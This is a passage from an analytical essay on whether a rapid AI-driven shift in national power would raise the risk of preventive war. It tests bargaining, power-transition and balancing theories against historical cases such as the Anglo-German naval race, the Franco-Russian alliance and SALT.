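The difference could come from how much each side would lose by attacking. The condition would hold easily if AGI let the leader win while losing only 5% of the stakes, but it would not hold if the trailing state expected to lose 30%. The leader would also know what AGI could do, while a government trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. Both reasons are consistent with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion, but the percentages are invented and do not prove it.

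The American nuclear monopoly supports the first finding better than the second. The United States expected to lose its monopoly but did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. However, it had few bombs and overestimated how long the monopoly would last. The leading country in AGI might have neither limitation, or it might be just as uncertain about when its rival would catch up.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of the same paper, keeps the framework but refers more broadly to preventive military action. The broader term matters because a government might attack a data centre without intending a full war. If the losses from a strike were only 1% of the stakes, a shift of about 3 points a year would make it worthwhile in Powell's formula. But the formula exaggerates this danger because it assumes that the winner of a fight eliminates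 the loser, whereas damaging a data centre only delays a rival, who can rebuild and retaliate.

The newsletter Import AI, in its summary of the revised paper, says that the AI race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It also describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since explaining how much AI could change might give leaders a reason to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant seems a poor solution, because a false rumour could alarm a government that knew little about AI as easily as a real advance could.

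### Gradual and abrupt gains

Pruet and colleagues compare two simple cases in which one country leads in AI and the other is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, and the trailing country can attack or wait. If capabilities improve smoothly with resources, the trailing country has little reason to attack, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If they improve in jumps that quickly bring a decisive advantage, the trailing country may expect to lose more by waiting than by going to war.

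This agrees with Powell's condition but leaves out a step, because Pruet and colleagues define gradual improvement by how capability changes with resources, while Powell's condition depends on how power changes over time. If a country multiplied its computing tenfold every year, even a smooth relationship between computing and capability could shift power quickly. Conversely, a sudden jump in capability could do little harm if armed forces needed ten years to use it.

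They also describe an intermediate case, in which AI becomes extraordinarily good at a few things, such as cyber operations, while remaining ordinary at the rest. This seems closest to present AI, and it makes p hard to estimate. A country might suddenly gain the ability to disrupt its rival's power stations without becoming any better at defending territory, which could shift p by 2 points or by 20, depending on the war.

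*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the United States and China. In its simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Repeating the game also makes it less stable, although repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI.

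Root's games and Chadefaux's model differ mainly in the choices they give states. Chadefaux lets a rising state give up capabilities and assumes that its rival can see the result, whereas Root's players choose between cooperation and sabotage. Neither shows which situation the United States and China are in, which depends on whether they can find an AI capability that both can count and that either could give up without losing too much.

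### When a shift is too fast to see or stop

The risk of preventive war should rise with the speed of a power shift, then fall once the shift is too fast for the declining state to react. Suppose that state's intelligence agencies need two months to notice a rival's gain, and its government needs three more to decide on an attack and prepare it. A shift that takes a year would leave seven months in which to attack, but one that takes four months would be over before the attack was ready.

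A government that understands this may act earlier, on a forecast instead of a measured change. Fast shifts strengthen Debs and Monteiro's prediction about attacks on suspicion and weaken the case for Chadefaux's bargains, because waiting for proof means waiting too long. The dangers from first strikes and from the cost of arming remain even if power shifts slowly.

If a shift in power finishes before anyone attacks, it does not have to end in war. Suppose the stakes are worth 100 units, war destroys 10% of them, and the rising state's chance of winning has gone from 43% to 65%. The rising state can now expect 58.5 units from fighting. If its rival knows this, the rival does better to concede that much and keep 41.5 than to fight for an expected 31.5, even though it has lost a great deal from the shift.

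The concession depends on the rival knowing that power has shifted. If it still believes that the rising state has a 43% chance of winning a war, it will think an offer of 45 units is generous, while the rising state will see it as less than it could win by fighting. They may then fight because they disagree about the present balance of power, even though neither fears the future. The rising state could correct the rival's belief by demonstrating what it can do. It could show off a new tank in a parade, but demonstrating a way into the rival's computer networks would show the rival which weakness to fix.

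## Testing power transition and power cycle theories

In bargaining theory, the declining state has the stronger motive for war because it expects to be weaker later. In power transition theory, war comes instead from a rising state that has become strong enough to challenge an international order it dislikes. That order includes borders, trade rules and each country's influence over international decisions, and most of it changes slowly. If AI shifted power within months, a country could become much stronger long before its place in the order improved.

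Three related theories, by Robert Gilpin, Charles Doran and George Modelski, also link war to the rise and decline of leading states. Almost all the evidence for the four theories comes from shifts in power that took decades.

### What takes time in each theory

| Theory | When war is most likely | What takes time | Could it happen in months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transition (Organski and Kugler) | A dissatisfied challenger nears parity with the dominant state | Industrial growth and the build-up of grievances | Growth only in extreme AI scenarios, but the grievances may already exist |
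| Gilpin | The international order no longer matches the distribution of power | Uneven growth opens a gap | Yes, if power moves fast enough |
| Power cycle (Doran) | A state's expectations about its future suddenly reverse | Forming those expectations and gaining a role abroad | The reversal could, the rest probably not |
| Long cycle (Modelski) | The world leader has worn down, after about a century | The leader's decline and the growth of its rivals | Not in the way the theory describes |

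A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958 and developed it with Jacek Kugler in a 1980 book. As Fogg (2009) summarises the theory in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, the dominant state uses its strength to create an order that suits it, and a dissatisfied challenger tries to change that order once its power approaches the dominant state's. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, Organski and Kugler attribute changes in power to the "manner and speed" of national growth, and add that a large gain frightens other states into trying to reverse it by war.

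Grievances take time to build, but they can build before power starts to shift. A government that has wanted to redraw a border for 50 years only needs to become strong enough to try.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow doubt that grievances would build up at all. A rising state should demand changes as soon as it can gain from them, and its rivals should grant them as it grows stronger. A predictable shift should then have the same effect whether it takes the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's power, so parity would have no special importance. This is one of the main objections to power transition theory, and a good one at historical speeds. But it assumes that both sides see the shift coming and have time to bargain. Faster change would weaken it, because a shift that took ten months might be over before they had agreed on what to negotiate.

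Researchers also struggle to measure dissatisfaction. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner acknowledged the problem in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996). According to Fogg, Lemke treats a fast military build-up by the weaker state as a sign that it wants to change the order. AI could easily make this sign misleading. If AI made a country's weapons factories twice as productive, its build-up would speed up even if its government were content with the order.

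### The gap between power and privileges

Gilpin argued that uneven growth unbalances the international system and that war restores the balance. P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies* notes that his argument does not rely on cycles. His mechanism requires a gap between a state's power and its place in the international order, and that gap can open at any speed.

A hypothetical example shows how the speed of a power shift affects the gap between a country's share of power and its share of benefits. Suppose a country has 80% of its rival's power, or 44% of their combined total, and receives 44% of the benefits the two states divide. As the country grows, its rival concedes 10% of any gap each year. At a growth differential of 3.1%, Germany's rate against Britain on CINC, the country reaches 120% of its rival's power in 13 years. It then has 55% of the combined power,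 and its share of the benefits lags by about 6 percentage points. At a differential of 50%, it reaches the same level in ten months, and the lag is almost 10 points because its rival has conceded very little.

Larger concessions by the rival would greatly reduce the lag only in the slow case. If the rival conceded 30% of the gap each year, the lag would fall to about 2.5 points after the slow rise but only to 9 after the fast one.

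*A Theory of Power Wars* supports Gilpin's idea with a formal model in which the main cause of war is a mismatch between military and political power. The result holds even in a static version of the model, so the mechanism doesn't depend on slow change. Players who look ahead are usually more aggressive, because war also changes each side's future power.

### Rise and decline without a change in growth

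Doran's theory concerns a state's share of the power held by all the leading states. His *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* shows that this share can rise, peak and fall even if each state grows at a constant rate. In the next example, state A doesn't grow, B grows by 3% a year and C by 6%.

| Year | Year if growth is ten times faster | A's share | B's share | C's share | What happens |
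|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% | A dominates |
| 50 | 5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | B overtakes A |
| 61 | 6.1 | 30% | 42% | 29% | B's share peaks |
| 73 | 7.3 | 20% | 40% | 40% | C overtakes B |

B's share rises only while B grows faster than the group average. As C gets larger, its growth pulls the average up until it passes B's 3%, and B's share starts to fall. A forecast based on the previous 50 years would suddenly be wrong, even though B's leaders have done nothing differently.

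Doran identifies four critical points at which such forecasts fail: the bottom of the cycle, the peak, and the two inflection points, where a state's rise or decline begins to slow. At each point, leaders have to revise what they expect their country to become, and Doran thinks the shock makes them fearful and prone to overreact. The same points occur in the faster version of the example, so the arithmetic holds at any speed.

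The psychology may not be the same when power shifts faster. Doran writes of foreign policy goals that a state may have held for generations. When B's share peaks, its leaders have watched their country rise for 61 years in the slow version but only six in the fast version, where many officials would remember when B was weak. A newly risen AI power might therefore give up its ambitions more easily than Germany did. But the shock could be severe for an established power, because it would have spent decades forming expectations that AI overturned in a year.

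Doran also distinguishes a state's power from its role, meaning what other states allow it to do abroad. Roles change slowly, so a rising state tends to have more power than role, and a declining state more role than power. A state would find it difficult to gain an accepted role in months, but it can lose one quickly. In 1852 France challenged Russia's traditional role as protector of Christians in the Ottoman Empire. When the sultan rejected Russia's claims, Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces, and by the end of 1853 the Crimean War had begun.

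According to a review on P2P Foundation, Doran and a co-author found that, among critical points, inflection points were more likely to lead to war than peaks. The reviewer doubts this result because parts of the method were ad hoc. An inflection point is also almost impossible to notice at the time, because a state's yearly gain hardly changes around it. Doran replies that leaders' expectations still reverse there. Faster shifts in power would make the effect of inflection points easier to test, because each year's change would be larger relative to the errors in the data.

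Modelski's theory is the hardest to apply to a rapid shift in power. He described world politics since about 1500 as a series of cycles, each lasting roughly a century. A global war produces a world leader, which sets up a new order, then gradually loses legitimacy and faces growing rivals until another global war produces its replacement. If AI displaced a leader within two years, this gradual decline would not have time to happen, and the theory would not explain the change. The theory also rests on only five cycles, led by Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States. Mandle revisits it with regressions that compare how fast two challengers rose, but these do not test whether a faster rise makes war more likely.

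### Twelve shifts between great powers

*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) compares several theories using the same twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945. In each pair, the weaker state's GDP changed by at least 20% relative to the stronger state's over about a decade. That is only about 2% a year, so these power shifts happened at ordinary speeds.

Lee thinks the declining state's military strategy decides whether a shift leads to war. An attrition strategy wears the enemy down in a series of frontal battles. A manoeuvre strategy goes around or through the enemy's line to paralyse its command and communications, as Germany did in France in 1940. A declining state with a manoeuvre strategy is dangerous for three reasons:

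- It expects to win quickly and cheaply.
- It has to keep its plan secret, so the rising state underestimates it and offers too little in negotiations.
- It may soon lose the chance to use the plan, because a growing rival can fill the gaps in its defences.

Lee predicted that declining states with manoeuvre strategies would start wars, and all five did. He also predicted that shifts would pass peacefully when the declining state had only an attrition strategy, but this happened in just two of seven cases. His theory therefore explained seven of the twelve outcomes. Power transition theory explained two, the fewest of the four theories he tested.

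The margin is less impressive than it looks. Lee counted a case as explained only if a theory predicted both whether war came and who started it. A rule that the declining state always attacks would have been right six times, one fewer than his theory. Also, eight of the ten wars were parts of the two world wars, so they are far from independent.

Lee's cases still fit power transition theory poorly. War broke out in four of the six cases where the rivals reached parity, and in all six where they did not. Fogg also found that states trying to change the existing order started only about half of the wars between close rivals near parity. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, reviewed the research on the theory and judged it weakest on when wars start, who starts them and what mechanism causes them. Anyone applying the theory to a faster shift would need those parts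 of it.

Lee's mechanism doesn't depend on slow change, and AI might strengthen it. He attributes manoeuvre strategies to good intelligence and strategic skill, and AI could improve both. A declining state that found a way into its rival's military networks would have a secret plan of attack that would take few resources but might not work for long. However, his evidence stops in 1945 because he thought nuclear weapons might change the logic. He lists two large shifts between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and neither led to a direct war.

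### Does speed itself raise the risk?

In Kim and Morrow's model, a rising state is more willing to fight if it is dissatisfied, tolerates risk and expects war to do it little harm. It is less willing to fight the faster it grows, because it gains more by waiting. These results come from calculations using typical values for the model's variables and have exceptions, but they suggest that rapid AI progress would make the leader in AI more willing to wait. The risk of war would then come more from the declining state, as bargaining theory also predicts.

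Fogg directly tested whether the speed of power shifts affects conflict, using CINC scores for nearly every pair of countries from 1821 to 2001. Each of the roughly 572,000 observations covers one pair in one year, and 616 of them include a conflict, a rate of 0.11%. Fogg measured how much the gap between two countries had changed over the previous five years, in either direction. Going from the slowest change to the fastest raised the yearly chance of conflict by about 6 percentage points, but most pairs changed much more slowly than that. A change one standard deviation faster than average raised the chance by about 0.2 percentage points, which is still large compared with the overall rate of 0.11%.

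Fogg concludes that faster transitions are more dangerous, but the test has several problems:

- It measures changes in points of world power. If two large countries have 20% and 16% of the world total and two small ones have 0.2% and 0.16%, the same percentage growth changes the gap 100 times as much in the large pair. Fogg controls for size, but this may not remove the whole effect.
- A separate test of proportional change, which is closer to the growth differential, found a slight effect in the opposite direction. But it treated closing and widening gaps as opposites, so if both are dangerous, their effects could cancel out.
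- Because CINC includes armed forces, a country that has already decided on war and is building up its army will show a fast shift before the fighting starts. Fogg acknowledges this possibility.
- The measure of conflict includes any use of force between states, so the result may not apply to major wars.

Other studies do not settle the matter. Fogg cites a 1997 study by Alsharabati, which concluded that slow transitions are riskier because rivals stay near parity for longer. Krainin also links slow shifts to preventive war. *Power Parity, Alliance, Differential Growth, and Great Power Wars* (2003) found no strong conclusion in the earlier research, but it did find that war becomes more likely when one side gains allies faster than the other. A treaty can add an ally's whole army in a day, so figures on national growth may miss some of the fast shifts in power that affect the risk of war.

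### How long would rivals stay near parity?

Researchers often count a challenger as having reached parity at 80% of the leader's power. If the dangerous range runs from 80% to 120%, the time a rising state spends in it is:

> time near parity = ln(1.2/0.8) ÷ growth differential = 0.405 ÷ growth differential

The last column of the table gives the yearly risk of war at which each passage would carry the same total risk as 13 years at 1% a year, or about 12%.

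| Growth differential, % a year | Time near parity | Yearly risk that gives the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 years | 0.3% |
| 3.1 | 13 years | 1% |
| 10 | 4 years | 3% |
| 50 | 10 months | 16% |

If the yearly risk stayed at 1%, the ten-month passage would carry a total risk of only 0.8%. A short passage is therefore safer unless the yearly risk rises at least in proportion to the speed.

Whether a country's power falls between 80% and 120% of its rival's depends on the measure used. On CINC, Germany reached 80% of Britain's power around 1902 and was still below 120% in 1914, which fits power transition theory well. China had passed through the same range on CINC by about 2006 without fighting the United States. On GDP at market exchange rates, China has not yet reached that range.

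A country can rise quickly to parity with its rival and still stay there for a long time. Suppose it climbs from 80% to 100% of its rival's power in five months, and the rival then gets equally good AI. The difference in their growth rates drops to zero, and the two could remain at parity for decades.

### Is a short passage safer?

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about this. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race could shorten that period, and AGI might help governments predict how a crisis would unfold.

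Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. Companies in a close race cut corners, and he notes that outside testing of new models now lasts days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. Automated systems might also escalate a conflict before people could intervene. The Cold War became fairly stable only after governments had spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and setting up channels for talks. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks.

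They agree more than they seem to, because Kreps argues for speed combined with openness. She assumes that governments can follow a rival's progress through signs such as published tests and the amount of computing it uses. Without those signs, a fast race would be as ambiguous as a slow one and leave less time to correct mistakes. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives much sooner, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do.

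Whether the quick, visible arrival of a new technology helps or hurts depends mainly on how governments learn to live with it. It helps if they learn by seeing what the technology can do, but hurts if they learn through years of talks and near misses. The nuclear case supports Brundage's view. Soviet and American leaders had seen what nuclear weapons could do by 1949, but their worst crisis came 13 years later, and they set up a hotline only after that.

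But this doesn't show that the yearly risk would rise 16-fold. As shifts get faster, the risk might rise very little and then jump. In the worked example of Powell's condition, war became unavoidable once the rising state's chance of winning was set to increase by 12 to 14 percentage points within a year, depending on how heavily leaders discounted the future. If a country starts at 80% of its rival's power and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined power, a differential of 50% raises that chance by about 12 points. That is near the threshold, so a small increase in speed could turn a fairly safe shift into a very dangerous one.

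A transition of ten months also leaves less time for small wars to break out than one of 13 years. This matters because Kim and Morrow argue that power transitions cause big wars indirectly, by setting off small ones that grow when alliances and linked disputes draw in other powers, as happened after Austria attacked Serbia in 1914. However, leaders might handle each small war worse if they were also struggling to understand a sudden change in power.

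### Which predictions carry over to AI

Gilpin's idea of a gap between the distribution of power and the international order applies best to faster shifts, because the order falls further behind when power moves faster. Organski and Kugler's emphasis on dissatisfaction also applies to countries that already have grievances. Their claim that parity is especially dangerous was doubtful at historical speeds, and faster change gives no new reason to believe it. Doran's reversals of expectation could still unsettle an established power, but a country that had risen within a few years might react differently from any in his data. Modelski's century-long cycle doesn't help predict what would happen in a shift that takes months.

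Lynch and Hoffman report that Graham Allison's team at Harvard studied 16 cases in which a rising power confronted an established one, and that 12 of them ended in war. This 75% rate is the best-known statistic about power transitions, but it is hard to use as a starting estimate for a contest over AI. Lynch and Hoffman describe such transitions as taking decades, so the cases offer almost no comparison between fast and slow ones and can't be used to tell whether a transition completed in a year would be more or less likely to lead to war.

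## Testing balancing and institutions: whether states have time to respond

A state facing a rising rival can go to war, but it can also arm itself, find allies, tie the rival into shared institutions or negotiate limits on weapons. These alternatives usually take years, so a power shift that takes months might be over before any of them has an effect.

Theories of international relations make three main predictions about such responses:

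- The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected states to balance against any state that threatens to dominate them. They can do this by arming or copying the stronger state's methods (internal balancing), or by forming alliances (external balancing).
- G. John Ikenberry argued in his 2001 book *After Victory* that a leading state can preserve an order it likes by binding itself and others to institutions while it is strong. Weaker states accept because the institutions restrain the leader too.
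- Supporters of arms control expect agreed limits and inspections to steady a rivalry, because each side then knows roughly what forces it will face.

None of these predictions includes a deadline. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, quote Waltz's view that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Balancing that comes after one state has become dominant could still fit this view, if the dominant state cannot stop its rivals from catching up. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to stop them, in which case they would have to complete their response before the shift in power was complete.

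### Comparing response time with shift time

A simple ratio tests whether it would:

> response-time ratio = time to complete the response ÷ time the shift takes

If the ratio is below 1, the response finishes before the shift does. We can use the previous section's example of a shift, in which a state climbs from 80% to 120% of its rival's power. This takes 13 years at a growth differential of 3.1% a year, four years at 10% and ten months at 50%.

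Past cases show how long states typically take to respond to a rival's buildup. In June 1900 Germany passed a law to double its planned battle fleet to 38 battleships over 17 years. In October 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the British navy, warned the Cabinet that Germany was designing this fleet for a war with Britain. Britain had taken over two years to recognize the threat, even though the German parliament had passed the law in public.

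Alliances take longer to form. Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in June 1890, which left Russia free to join France. French and Russian generals signed a draft military convention in August 1892, and the two governments confirmed it in January 1894.

| Response | Time taken | Ratio, 13-year shift | Ratio, 4-year shift | Ratio, 10-month shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing: Britain and the German fleet, 1900–02 | 2.3 years | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
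| Alliance: France and Russia, 1890–94 | 3.5 years | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Noticing, then forming an alliance | 5.8 years | 0.4 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Weapon: the battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, 1905–06 | 1.2 years | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Weapon: the F-35 fighter, from contract to first combat-ready squadron, 2001–15 | 13.8 years | 1.1 | 3.4 | 17 |
| Treaty: the first US–Soviet limits on strategic weapons (SALT I), 1969–72 | 2.5 years | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

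At the historical rate, every response except the F-35 would finish before the shift did. At 10% a year, a government could form an alliance in time only if it noticed the danger almost at once. At 50% a year, none of these responses would finish in time, not even the *Dreadnought*, which Britain built unusually fast.

The result depends on the start date. France had wanted an ally against Germany since losing the war of 1870–71. Counting from 1871, the alliance took 23 years, and the ratio is 1.8 even for the slow shift. Counting from the later date measures how long two willing states took to agree, while counting from 1871 measures how long France was exposed without an ally.

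It also matters whether a partial response helps. An alliance adds nothing until both sides commit to it, then adds a great deal at once. The Franco-Russian convention of 1894 promised 1.3 million French soldiers and 700,000 to 800,000 Russians against Germany, so France's side grew by more than half when it took effect. Naval strength can be added one ship at a time. A single *Dreadnought* was not enough to counter the German fleet, but Britain kept building, and by August 1914 had 29 of these large modern warships to Germany's 17. Balancing worked in this naval race partly because Germany's plan was so slow.

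Governments can form alliances much faster in an emergency. Britain and the Soviet Union, both already convinced of the danger, signed an agreement 20 days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Without an invasion, modern alignments don't seem to form any faster than older ones. Lynch dates the current partnership between China and Russia from 2014, but the two countries did not declare that it had "no limits" until February 2022. The partnership still does not oblige either country to defend the other.

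### Submarines designed for slow progress

Fielding a weapon on time is not enough if the weapon is soon out of date. The United States plans to build twelve *Columbia*-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, each designed to serve for about 42 years. In the scenario from Pruet and colleagues, progress in undersea sensing becomes ten times faster from 2030, so by 2040 the science reaches the level otherwise expected in 2130. If the submarines retire in about 2080, that level is 50 years beyond the most advanced science their designers had to plan for.

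All this would happen before the last of the twelve submarines first deployed. A navy that expected its submarines to serve through four decades of scientific progress would see that much progress in about four years.

Pruet and colleagues describe how AI might help to find materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would let navies use superconducting sensors more widely. These sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but current ones must be kept very cold. Nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough, and the tenfold speed-up is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues also quote Kapoor and Narayanan's opposite view that AI could slow science by making flawed theories predict well enough for researchers to keep using them.

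Even if the science moved that fast, the state hunting the submarines would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean, which would take years, as producing any new weapon does. The submarines' owner could use those years to change its patrols, buy decoys or depend more on other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. The example is more convincing as a warning about procurement, because a government that has committed itself to one design for half a century has given up much of its ability to respond.

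### How late Britain noticed

Waltz's theory barely covers how leaders find out that power has shifted, but a government that doesn't realise it is declining has no reason to look for allies. In *The Weary Titan*, Friedberg studies how leaders learn of such shifts, using Britain between 1895 and 1905 as his case.

Friedberg begins with two ways leaders might judge power. They might compare statistics on trade and armies, adjusting policy as the numbers change. Or they might rely on a settled picture of their country and its rivals, which changes only after a shock or when new people take office. Friedberg cites research by Karl Deutsch and Richard Merritt, who found that events could take two decades or more to change such beliefs, and often had their full effect only with a new generation.

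Britain did some of each. Separate departments argued about trade, public finance, the navy and the army, and no one was responsible for assessing them together. They relied on simple indicators, such as whether Britain had as many battleships as the next two navies combined. Middle-ranking and senior officials tended to see the problems first, but were widely heard only in a crisis. In response, Britain gave up its naval supremacy outside Europe with little debate, wrongly decided that it had reached the limit of what it could afford, and put off thinking about a large land war.

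The delay was longest for industry. At the average rate in Bairoch's figures, the United States passed Britain in manufacturing in about 1891. The politician Joseph Chamberlain began campaigning for tariffs to protect British industry 12 years later, in 1903, and voters rejected the idea in 1906. A 12-year delay would use up almost all of a 13-year shift.

Some historians think there was less decline to notice. In a collection of essays reviewed by E-International Relations, John Maurer describes the Britain of 1914 as "no weary titan but a formidable Great Power". This is compatible with most of Friedberg's evidence, because Britain kept its share of the world's warships while its share of industry fell, but it makes the British delay look more reasonable.

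### Does a faster decline bring a faster response?

Slow decline may be hard to notice because each year's change is small. At a differential of 3.1% a year, a rival goes from 80% of a country's power to 82.5% in the first year, a change well within the error of most estimates. At a differential of 50%, it goes from 80% to 132% in the same time. Friedberg cites Robert Jervis's conclusion that people can explain away unwelcome facts that arrive one at a time, but find it harder when many arrive together. Deutsch and Merritt, however, found that even spectacular events rarely changed public beliefs permanently.

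*Graceful Decline* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) provides the best evidence on speed. It identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost its place in the ranking of economies for at least five years. In 11 to 15 of these cases, the state retrenched, meaning it cut its commitments abroad to match its reduced means. The faster a state declined, the more drastically it retrenched.

Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary of the study, gives the details:

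| Over five years | Great powers in decline | Other great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% |
| Change in military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% |

States in large declines also signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, against 1.75 for the average great power.

Declining states respond, and they respond more when they fall faster. But they do only half of what Waltz predicted, looking for allies while letting their own forces fall behind. That could be a sensible way to save money during a long economic decline, but it would be much riskier if the rival's gain were in military AI and the new allies had nothing to match it.

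The study also leaves out the shifts that matter most here. It does not count a state that lost its rank and regained it within five years, or a military advantage that never showed up in GDP. A government can negotiate several agreements at once, so signing 3.6 in five years does not mean that each one took 17 months. MacDonald and Parent therefore give good reason to think that leaders react to the speed of a shift, but not that they could react within ten months.

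### Balancing often failed when there was time

Historically, states have not reliably balanced against powerful rivals even when they had enough time, so speed may not be the main worry. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight international systems outside modern Europe, covering about 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. In the book-length version of the project, Kaufman and colleagues report that single states repeatedly came to dominate their systems, including in the ancient Middle East and the Mediterranean under Rome.

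In the 350s BC, the Chinese state of Qin began the reforms that made it powerful. It unified China when it conquered its last rival in 221 BC, so the other states had about 135 years to stop it. They formed coalitions, but Qin broke them up by bribing officials and making separate deals.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing can be "slow and inefficient":

- Every state would like the others to bear the cost. Suppose five states would each lose 30 units if a neighbour conquered them all, and any four could stop it at a cost of 10 units each. All five would gain from a coalition, but each does best if the other four pay.
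- States may disagree about who the threat is. A weaker enemy next door can look more dangerous than a stronger one far away.
- Copying the leader's methods hurts powerful people at home, who resist reform.
- The rising state can offer some of its opponents a share of the gains.

Faster change makes some of these problems worse, because states have less time to agree on how to share the burden. But it could also help the balancing states. Qin used its 135 years to divide its enemies, and a state that rose in ten months would have less time to do that, though it might not need to.

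These cases may exaggerate how often balancing would fail today. Ancient empires grew stronger with each territory they conquered, which is harder to do in a world of nationalism and nuclear weapons. Balancing also had a better record in modern Europe. Lynch describes how Britain's support for its allies failed to stop Napoleon between 1803 and 1809 but succeeded in 1813 and 1814, when Britain combined its navy and money with Prussia's army in a coalition that also included Russia. Balancing took ten years to work, and by then France had conquered much of the continent.

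Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* (2009), which introduces a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the strong versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version might hold if it claims only that states try to balance, not that they necessarily achieve a balance. This weaker version is the one to apply to AI, and it gives good reason to expect China to respond to an American lead but much less reason to expect the response to succeed.

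### Binding a leader that is still getting stronger

Ikenberry's theory also depends on timing in another way. A leading state has most reason to accept institutions that limit its power if it expects to weaken later, because those institutions can then protect it. After 1945 the United States had an enormous advantage that it could not expect to keep. It had plenty of time to set up such institutions, since the NATO treaty took about a year to negotiate and the American lead in manufacturing lasted more than a decade.

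The United States also tried and failed to restrain the Soviet Union by agreement. In June 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control and offered to give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither country trusted the other to follow through if it acted first, and by May 1948 the United Nations commission handling the talks had reported a deadlock. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb 15 months later.

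A leader in AI might find binding even less attractive. If it expected to be twice as strong next year, it would do better to wait and set the terms then. Its rivals would expect this and have little reason to believe promises it made now. If it expected to lose its lead within six months, it would want to lock in its advantage, but a negotiation as quick as NATO's would take twice as long as the lead would last. The theory therefore works best for a leader whose advantage is large, lasting and slowly shrinking, like America's after 1945.

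States don't have to negotiate institutions that already exist, but those institutions may not survive a fast shift in power. Lynch argues that a dominant power's institutions last only as long as its advantage in power can sustain them. Ikenberry expects them to last longer, because members find it easier to keep institutions that work than to replace them. This disagreement matters more if power shifts quickly, because any surviving institutions would have to work under a completely different distribution of power.

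### Treaties that fall behind the technology

A treaty can be out of date on the day governments sign it. The United States and the Soviet Union began the SALT talks in November 1969. In 1970 the United States started deploying missiles that each carried three warheads. The agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. The treaty still helped, because it limited missile defences and got the two governments into the habit of talking. But a ratio of 0.2 would have given a misleading impression of how well arms control was keeping up, since the negotiators finished in time to limit launchers but not warheads.

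Limits on military AI would also be hard to verify, even if AI developed slowly. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors could check a limit only with extensive access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets.

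This could save time, because a small group can agree faster than the whole world, and a rule about marking military systems would not need renegotiating whenever models improved. Limits on AI capability would go out of date sooner. But the cartel would not slow a shift in power, and a state about to gain a large advantage would have a strong reason to hide its military systems among its civilian ones.

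### Can states gain time?

AI could speed up states' responses as well as the shifts in power. It might spot a rival's build-up in satellite images, draft a treaty in an afternoon or help to design a weapon. If shifts became 16 times faster, responses would also have to become 16 times faster to keep the response-time ratio the same. Noticing a threat and then forming an alliance, which takes 5.8 years in the table, would have to take just over four months.

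The Franco-Russian alliance suggests why that would be difficult. It took about 42 months to form, and 16 of them passed between the generals' draft and final approval, while the Tsar hesitated. If AI had made everything else ten times faster, the alliance would still have taken about 19 months, nearly twice as long as the fastest shift in the table. AI can speed up drafting and analysis much more easily than it can make a ruler decide whom to trust. But the leading state's army and economy also need time to adopt AI, so the shift may be slower than progress in AI suggests.

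States can also gain time by responding to an expected shift in power before it happens. In 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and ordered eight large warships instead of the four it had first planned. By 1912 Germany had far fewer ships than the Admiralty had predicted, but the extra ships still helped Britain stay ahead. An early response can therefore succeed even when the forecast behind it is wrong, but it costs money and can alarm a rival that was not planning anything. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* examines how the value of delay affects whether states balance. A government that waits learns more about its rival, but the faster power might shift, the more it risks by waiting.

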